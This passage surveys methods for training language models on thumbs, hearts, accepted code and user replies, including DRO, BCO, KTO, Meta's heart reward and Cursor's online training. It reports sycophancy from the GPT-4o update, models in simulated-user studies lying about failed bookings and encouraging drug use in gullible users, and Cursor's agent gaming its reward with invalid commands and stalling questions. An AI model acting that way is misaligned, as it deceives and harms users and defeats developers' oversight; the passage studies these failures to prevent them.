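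DPO doesn't have this problem because the term that depends on the prompt cancels. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, found a way to handle the term with a single answer. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network, V(x), to estimate it:

loss = ½ × (reward − V(x) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])².

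The reward can be a score, or 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. At the start of training the logarithm is zero, so the best V(x) is the average reward for the prompt. Suppose the network has learned from similar prompts that people approve 28% of answers about burnt cakes and 72% of sourdough names. The reward is then 0.10 higher than expected for the better cake answer and 0.10 lower than expected for the worse sourdough name, so training correctly raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second.

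DRO brings back a value function, V(x), and only works if V(x) is accurate. A prompt that occurs only once gives the network little to learn from.

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with two T5 models, of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's answers beat KTO's in 63.4% of cases for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. In another test, replacing DRO's separate values with a single value for the whole batch reduced its win rate against the SFT model from 76.6% to 72.1%.

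The comparison with KTO was not entirely fair, even though the team tried three values of β for KTO and only the default for DRO. DRO trained on the full scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above the batch average. Some prompts also had several scored answers, which makes V(x) easier to learn than it would be from users' clicks. Richemond and colleagues present thumbs-up data as the main reason for their method but did not test it on such data.

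### BCO: training the policy as a classifier

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as ordinary classification. In their method, BCO, the policy's implied reward has to predict the label:

- for an answer labelled good, loss = −log σ(βr − δ)
- for an answer labelled bad, loss = −log σ(δ − βr)

The shift δ is halfway between the average βr of the good answers and that of the bad ones.

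Jung and colleagues proved that for any pair, the sum of these two losses is larger than the DPO loss. Reducing the sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even if the two answers never appear together in training. A well-chosen shift δ also lowers this bound. For example, if βr is −1 for the good answer and −3 for the bad one, the DPO loss is 0.13. The two BCO losses add up to 1.36 when δ is 0 and 0.63 when δ is −2.

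KTO could not use a reference point of −2, because it replaces negative estimates with zero. Jung and colleagues argue that this hinders training, since the average implied reward of the training answers has to fall below zero as the policy moves away from the reference model. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with KTO, the reference point z₀ soon dropped to zero, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with DPO or BCO.

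Ethayarajh and colleagues had warned that z₀ would approach zero if SFT had already used the good answers, as it had in this experiment. The problem may be smaller without the SFT stage. But *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, also found KTO's rewards and gradients unstable. It attributed the instability to the reference point and changed how the formula uses that point.

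BCO also differs from KTO in how it treats surprising labels. For an answer labeled good whose score is 4 below the reference point, BCO's step is 0.98β, while KTO's is 0.018β. BCO's largest updates therefore come from the examples that KTO is most likely to ignore, which should help if the labels are right and hurt if they are wrong.

The experiments do not show which approach is better. KTO with a logarithmic loss did much worse than standard KTO in the UltraFeedback table, but that version kept KTO's reference point. Jung and colleagues changed both the loss and the reference point and got better results than with KTO.

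The tests used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two datasets of split comparisons, KTO improved on SFT but usually did worse than DPO, while BCO was about as good as DPO. On a third dataset, HelpSteer2, a helpfulness rating of 4 counted as good and anything lower as bad. BCO beat DPO there on all four models, and KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

DPO may have had a disadvantage here. The team made its pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner, so an answer rated 2 beat one rated 1. BCO and KTO treated both of those answers as bad.

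Two already fine-tuned chat models, trained further on HelpSteer2, had these scores:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is within the margins of error, which are about ±2 points. KTO did worse than DPO in three columns and tied in the fourth, and it lowered Qwen's AlpacaEval score.

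The learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, may also have hurt KTO's results. Jung and colleagues used the same rate for every method, a tenth or less of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. The KTO paper's main experiments also used DPO's lower rate, but with a different optimiser. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have favoured longer answers. On the split comparisons, the methods with higher win rates wrote longer ones. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama on UltraFeedback, DPO averaged 326 tokens, BCO 333 and KTO 298.

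Jung and colleagues name the lack of real binary annotations as the main limitation of their work.

### KTO in other teams' experiments

The developers of a method have an interest in its success, so comparisons by other researchers are useful. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes with the same code, data and learning rate. The training pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

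| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |

KTO tied with DPO on the smallest model, led by 2 points on the next and trailed by almost 4 on the largest. None of these results is close to the 13.5-point lead in the KTO paper, although that model was trained on general UltraFeedback data, not maths problems. The table omits the 3-billion-parameter models because they often failed to put their answers in the required format and so scored very low.

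Li also ran DPO and 19 alternatives, including KTO, five times each on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of tests. On harder maths problems that the models had not trained on, five methods, including SFT and KTO, finished within 0.54 points of each other. Li concludes that model size matters far more than the loss function. These results give little reason to prefer KTO when pairs are already available. KTO's rough tie with DPO is encouraging for someone who has only binary labels, but KTO's labels here also came from pairs.

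*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used labels that were binary from the start. Qwen3-8B answered factual questions with and without writing out its reasoning. The reasoning counted as good if only the answer with reasoning was correct, and as bad if only the answer without reasoning was correct. This gave 4,830 good examples and 2,143 bad ones, none paired with a second answer for comparison.

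Accuracy on a set of science questions, SciQ, varied from model to model:

| Model | Before | SFT | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.6 | 36.1 | 28.5 |

KTO did slightly better than SFT on the two Qwen3 models, though both methods made the smaller one worse. SFT did much better than KTO on the DeepSeek model. The study did not include DPO. A program checked the answers, so the labels were more consistent than users' opinions would be.

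### Personalising a model with other people's writing

Ma and colleagues built their personalisation method on BCO, using the target user's past writing as the good examples and other people's as the bad ones. But much of what other people write would suit the target user. A model that learns to avoid everything in other people's reviews may also avoid clear sentences and relevant details.

Their correction comes from *positive-unlabelled learning*, a way to train a classifier when some examples are known to be positive and the rest are a mixture. Let α be the estimated share of other people's writing that fits the target user's preferences. With L₊ as the average BCO loss for texts treated as good and L₋ for texts treated as bad, the total is

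loss = L₊(own texts) + max(0, L₋(others' texts) − α × L₋(own texts)) / (1 − α).

Suppose α is 0.4, and L₋ is 0.9 for other people's texts and 1.2 for the user's own. The formula treats 40% of the other people's texts as similar to the user's, so they contribute 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 to the 0.9. Subtracting this leaves 0.42, which is divided by the remaining share of 0.6 to give a loss of 0.70 for the texts that really are different.

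Ma and colleagues also keep separate running averages of the rewards for the user's texts and for other people's. Otherwise, a large number of other people's texts could pull BCO's reference point towards their rewards.

They tested the method on five writing tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote:

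| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Posts on a topic | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| DPO with generated negatives (CoPE) | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| Corrected BCO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

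Without the correction, KTO and BCO did worse than SFT on all five tasks, so treating other people's writing as bad made the results worse. With the correction, the method had the best ROUGE-1 score on every task. It beat CoPE, which makes its own pairs by generating a worse answer to each of the user's prompts, by 0.006 to 0.020.

The correction works best when the user has written a lot. With less than half of the user's history, training on one and a half times as many texts from other people as from the user gave worse results than training on equal numbers. The user does not have to label anything, but the developer needs access to other people's raw writing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is a privacy risk and rules out some uses, such as training on a person's own device.

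## Thumbs, hearts and accepted suggestions in deployed products

Most of the "good" and "bad" labels in the tests of KTO and BCO came from comparisons, ratings or automatic checks. In a deployed product, the labels come from users who press a button when they feel like it, without instructions, while trying to get something else done. Their clicks cost the developer almost nothing, but users reward some behaviour that no developer would ask an annotator to reward.

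### Meta's hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to react with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often as a warm way to end a chat.

The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with new users returning than thumbs-up were. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for some first-day activity, such as the number of prompts, but people who already like a chatbot are probably more likely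 both to press hearts and to return, so getting more hearts from the same people may not make them more likely to stay.

To train a reward model, the team collected a million responses, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. It labeled responses with a heart 1 and all others 0. At the natural rate, a million responses would include only about 1,000 hearts, so the team raised the share of hearts to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so when the classifier predicts a 50% chance of a heart, the real chance is about 0.9%. The order of the scores should stay the same, and picking the best of several responses depends mostly on that order.

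On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier, a version of Llama 3 8B, scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. But the two responses came from different conversations, so part of this accuracy may come from recognising the kind of chat in which people press hearts.

In a more useful test, ten versions of Meta's model answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared each version's average classifier score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, which is impressive even for ten data points. It suggests that a company can use the classifier to identify a version that users will like less before releasing it. However, Meta had not trained any of these versions directly on hearts, so the correlation is little evidence of how well the scores predict hearts once a model is trained to raise those scores.

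The training system is not simple, even though each label is a single tap. Meta added the heart classifier to its RLHF pipeline without replacing any existing part, and used it alongside a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model, both trained on comparisons by expert annotators. Each of the three had its own set of prompts. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 generated four responses at a time and was trained on the best, with a KL penalty. Each run took one to two days on 256 processors.

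The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then assigned users to them at random:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
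| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts, so the percentages correspond to roughly 1,000, 1,100 and 1,280 hearts. With the margin of error, the increase is about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The true ranges are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts.

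Meta reports the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero point. The differences between scores are easier to interpret. The aggressive version scores 0.25 below the baseline, so the helpfulness model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, it predicts about 52%.

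The extra hearts came mainly from a change of tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling true statements from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style.

The versions trained on hearts also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one as they leave. The classifier could not distinguish farewells that pleased users from farewells that merely came at the end of a pleasant chat. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for instance to a user typing gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

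Lowering the weight on hearts limited the problem. The team suggests it might work better to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a needless "bye" would get no reward.

### Who clicks, and what a missing click means

Meta's label of 0 covers people who disliked the answer, people who liked it and moved on, and people who have never discovered that holding a finger on a message opens a menu. The chance of a heart is really a product:

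P(heart) = P(satisfied) × P(presses the button, if satisfied).

Suppose "356 °F" satisfies 90% of the cooks who ask about the oven, and one in 2,000 of the satisfied cooks presses the heart, for a rate of 0.045%. "356 °F. Happy baking, my friend!" satisfies only 80%, but because it is warmer, one in 500 of the satisfied cooks presses the heart. Its rate is 0.16%, more than three times as high, although fewer cooks like it. DRO corrects for prompts whose users are hard to please, but that would not help here because both answers respond to the same prompt.

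Positive-unlabelled learning, which Ma and colleagues used for personal writing, treats unmarked examples as a mixture of good and bad. Its usual form assumes that the people who click are a random sample of the people who are satisfied, which is doubtful when hearts cluster in companionship and farewells. A developer could instead discard every response without a click, but the data would then describe only the small group that clicks. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

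The design of a feedback button affects who clicks it and what they mean by it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration with the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The other 32 almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some products accepted both kinds on the web but only negative feedback in the mobile app. A team that trains on such data would find a higher share of negative labels from phones, even if phone users were just as satisfied.

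Frik and colleagues also had 24 eBay employees assess feedback tools from eBay and other companies, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. The users readily chose the thumbs when an answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When the imagined problem was serious, such as a harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report the problem. A low rate of thumbs-down is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

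Users also disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to the answer or to the whole feature, even when the screen showed only one answer. If a cook presses thumbs-down because the recipe app is slow, the training data will include that as a negative rating of the answer "356 °F".

Buttons that appear only when the user hovers over an answer or presses and holds it, such as Meta's heart, were harder to find. All the users noticed thumbs placed just below the answer, and most preferred them to the alternatives. One user said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray".

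The researchers recommend putting visible thumbs right below the answer, with a label that says what the feedback is about, and using the same form on every device. They also recommend a few optional categories, a text box and a separate way to report serious problems. They advise against using only "helpful" and "not helpful" as labels, because these words draw attention away from issues such as bias. They also say companies should explain what they do with the data. Some products sent the vote before showing the privacy notice.

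These recommendations are sensible, but the study tested whether people understood the form, not whether a better form gives better training data. All 13 users were 36 or older and already had eBay accounts.

### Reading without clicking

Chang and colleagues tested whether they could tell which answer a person prefers from scrolling and mouse movements, which even people who never press a feedback button produce. In the study, 59 crowd workers asked chatbots 1,336 questions about topics they had chosen. About ten times a second, software recorded the mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In 695 cases, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better.

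A reward model given only the text predicted the choice 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The answers came from four capable models and were hard to tell apart by quality. A simple classifier that used the movements and the length of the texts reached 64%. The workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

Mouse data was more useful than gaze data from the webcam. Accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data and to 63% without the gaze data. People have to move the mouse over a long answer to scroll through it, so its position shows roughly what they are reading.

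The researchers then trained eight small models with DPO on the predicted preferences. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10. The text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12 over SFT, and the predictions from mouse movements and text length raised it by 0.35. Adding the gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, probably because webcam tracking is noisy. The workers' stated choices raised the score by only 0.11, but the comparison is uneven because only the predictions included a measure of confidence.

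The 64% accuracy is probably an overestimate, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using the whole dataset, including the cases they later tested on. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%. The conditions were also artificial, because the workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and knew they would have to judge the answers.

A reward model of this kind can only score answers that users have already read, so it cannot replace the usual reward model in reinforcement learning. It also raises a privacy problem, because few people expect a company to treat their mouse movements as feedback, as it would a deliberate thumbs-up. The researchers warn that their work might encourage companies to track users without consent.

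### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In the update, OpenAI changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One of its existing reinforcement learning rewards, which the company calls its primary reward signal, had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal.

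OpenAI attributes only part of the result to the thumbs. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and was "likely amplifying the shift". It presents this as an early assessment and gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. That description fits the thumbs but could also cover other signals.

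The update passed OpenAI's checks. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured the same approval that training had just increased, and a model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering users would be expected to do well.

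Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

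OpenAI did not abandon thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

### Comparisons reward flattery too

Replacing thumbs with comparisons would not remove the problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic model to see which features predicted the annotators' choices.

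Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which response annotators preferred. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was mild. Annotators also had better preferences, such as for truthful responses.

Training can amplify mild preferences. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and a flattering answer scores 0.4 higher than an otherwise identical honest one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering answer would win 60% of comparisons. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.4/β). The share of flattering answers rises to 36% when β is 0.5 and to 93% when β is 0.1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyzes this kind of shift for training with a KL penalty and for best-of-n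 sampling.

In practice the effects are mixed because a reward model's score also depends on other things. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced two forms. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so human comparisons cannot be its only source.

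The same team wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the answer that agreed with the user still won 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each of those answers from 4,096 attempts.

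Human judges also became less reliable on the harder misconceptions, even though they were outsiders who did not hold the mistaken belief. A user who presses thumbs-up often does hold it, and so should be a worse judge than they were.

Newer evidence suggests that the choice of judges matters a great deal. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement that is warranted from agreement that is not. They had a language model grade how agreeable each response was in three comparison datasets, and whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

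| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they clearly preferred the response that sided with them. For such claims, the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the response that did not side with the user.

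All three datasets contain comparisons, so the form of the feedback cannot explain the difference. Arena voters judge answers in their own chats and probably pick what they personally like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, may have thought more about those values when judging. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the table does not isolate the effect of who is judging. Still, it gives a reason to expect more flattery from user feedback, whatever its form, than from annotators' comparisons.

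### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model might learn to do to win approval beyond fairly mild tactics like flattery. They used language models to play the users and rate the answers because testing this on real people would have been unethical.

They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training. In each round, the current model talked to the simulated users. The conversations with especially high ratings counted as thumbs-up and those with especially low ratings as thumbs-down. KTO then trained the model on these labels, and the next round began. The researchers set up four situations:

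- **Therapy:** a user wants to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and rewards encouragement.
- **Booking:** a user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure whether to try something harmful and gives better ratings after going ahead.
- **Politics:** a user with strong opinions rewards agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. It learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because the user could not tell and gave a good rating. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, developed similar behaviour.

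At first, every simulated user could be won over this way, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated that experiment with a group in which most users gave harmful encouragement bad ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the others appropriate advice.

The sensible majority offers little protection because a policy assigns probabilities to responses separately for each prompt. Bad ratings from 98% of users make harmful encouragement less likely in replies to people like them, but the model can still learn to answer differently when the conversation suggests that the user is gullible. In the main experiment, the user's description hinted at gullibility, but the result held when the researchers removed the explicit hints. A paid annotator is harder to target because the model usually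 has no information about who will judge its answer.

The safeguards only partly helped. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. The mixing improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which would make the remaining problem harder to notice. Those tests often missed the harmful models anyway. With 2% of users susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

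Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but no version of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about the ticket. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination, and the filter missed this.

The experiments show that training with KTO can produce these strategies when they earn good ratings, but not how often real users would rate them well. The researchers designed the situations so that harmful answers would earn good ratings, and they concede that the advice task is unrealistic. The models are also small and now old.

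Some evidence from real users is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 0.08% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the assistant validated what the user already believed, including theories of persecution.

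Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than usual. A reward model trained on preferences did not reliably discourage such answers either. These conversations are often emotional, which may itself lead people to click more, but training on the clicks has the same effect whatever the cause.

### Accepted and rejected code

A programmer's reaction to suggested code is tied more closely to the task. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts and suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains on programmers' decisions to accept or reject these suggestions.

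Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to stay silent. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward is 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. At 10%, it is −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The real reward also depends on other factors, including the suggestion's length.

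The method is close to plain REINFORCE. Each suggestion receives its reward from the person who saw it, so training doesn't need a second answer for comparison or a reward model to score unseen answers. GitHub Copilot, by contrast, used a separate small model in 2022 to hide weak suggestions, apparently by predicting whether the programmer would accept them.

Cursor's approach needs fewer models but a very fast release process. The REINFORCE formula holds only for suggestions from the current policy, so after each update Cursor must release the new version and collect fresh user reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours. This approach works because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, a volume few products could match.

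The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The improvement came almost entirely from removing suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful but does not show that the model writes better code.

A missing click is more informative in Tab than under a chatbot's answer, because Tab's users have to do something next, and if they type their own code instead, they have rejected the suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reconstruction of this kind of training, gives one possible definition of the label. The software records a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. This rule would count a long suggestion as rejected if someone spent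 12 seconds checking it before accepting it, so it may favour code that people can approve quickly.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) extended the approach to Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Composer edits whole files and runs commands, so users have no single key to press to accept its work. Cursor instead derives rewards from how users respond, and can release a new version every five hours. In a live test, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Edit survival is a better measure than acceptance because people often find a mistake only after accepting the code.

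Composer also exploited gaps in this reward, in two cases by avoiding a label altogether. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent had issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later the agent began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

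Jackson and colleagues argue that users who are trying to get work done are hard to fool, so every such trick soon shows up as a problem to fix. This is plausible for code, because a program that does not run annoys its user within minutes. It is much less plausible when someone asks a chatbot whether a quarrel was the other person's fault. That user may never find out that the answer was wrong, and may have pressed thumbs-up because of the error.

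## Learning from what users say and correct

Cursor counts dissatisfied replies when it calculates Composer's reward, but a reply often contains more than dissatisfaction. A cook who types "I just need the number" under Answer B, the bare formula, has given both a *verdict*, by rejecting the answer, and a *direction*, by describing a better one. A thumbs-down would record the verdict just as well, but no button records the direction. Methods for training on replies differ mainly in how much of the direction they keep.

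### Verdict and direction

The cook could send many other messages after Answer B:

| Next message | Verdict | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| "I just need the number." | Bad | Leave out the formula |
| "Explain why that works." | Bad | Add to the formula |
| "What is 180 °C in Fahrenheit?" | Bad | None |
| "Thanks!" | Good, or merely polite | None |
| "How long does a sponge cake take?" | Unclear | None |

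The first two messages are both complaints, but the cooks want opposite changes. Suppose the policy gives the formula a probability of 0.6, the bare number 0.2 and the formula with an explanation 0.2. If each complaint becomes a reward of −1, REINFORCE lowers the formula's raw score by 0.4 units and raises the other two answers' scores by 0.2 each. The update is the same for both cooks, so only later feedback can show which alternative each wanted. The −1 also penalizes every token of the formula, including the correct 9, 5 and 32.

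Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much each part of a complaint helps a model revise an answer. They took answers to difficult maths and programming questions and had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error into each, such as a reversed condition or the wrong software library. Models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback. These are the percentages of errors they fixed:

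| Feedback | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 86.3 |
| "This is wrong" | 59.5 | 89.7 |
| The problem | 65.9 | 92.8 |
| The problem and how to fix it | 80.8 | 95.6 |

For Qwen3-8B, the verdict alone produced about a third of the improvement that full feedback did. The stronger model found most errors unaided, so it had less to gain. The feedback was synthetic and clearer than most users' complaints, and the experiment involved no training, so the results show how much information a reply can contain but not how much of it a model would retain.

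### From a reply to a label

The simplest way to train on users' replies is to use them only to rate the model's answers. A judge model reads an answer and the user's next message, then labels the answer good, bad or neutral. The labels can be used with KTO or any other method that accepts unpaired data.

Users often give feedback on a chatbot's answers during a conversation. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled 109 conversations from two public collections. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people test chatbots, 43 of the 74 second messages from users contained feedback on the first answer. In WildChat, where people mostly used the chatbot for everyday tasks, 30 of 34 did. Users rarely praised an answer. Most of the feedback was negative: users rephrased the request, asked for missing information or pointed out an error, with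 or without a correction.

Finding this feedback automatically is harder. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models should do better, but people don't always agree on which messages contain feedback either. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

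A team with many conversations can discard the unclear ones and still have enough left. WildFeedback, a dataset that Taiwei Shi and colleagues published in 2024, keeps only about 3% of WildChat, or around 20,000 conversations, selected for signs such as dissatisfaction and requests for corrections.

Even correctly identified praise can be a poor reason to reinforce an answer. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts for praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, some users praised the chatbot for complying with inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training that treats praise as a positive label would reward the model for this compliance.

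*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge of this kind to train a personal agent while people work with it. The judge gives −1 if the user repeats a question or asks the agent to redo or change something, +1 if the user says thanks or the task moves on as expected, and 0 if the message is ambiguous. The system uses this score directly as the reward because a live conversation has only one answer to each prompt and nothing to compare it with.

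The instruction to treat moving on as success is risky because users may also move on from an answer that didn't help. If a cook gives up on Answer B, looks up the temperature elsewhere and returns to ask about baking times, the formula could still get a +1.

### Rewriting the answer

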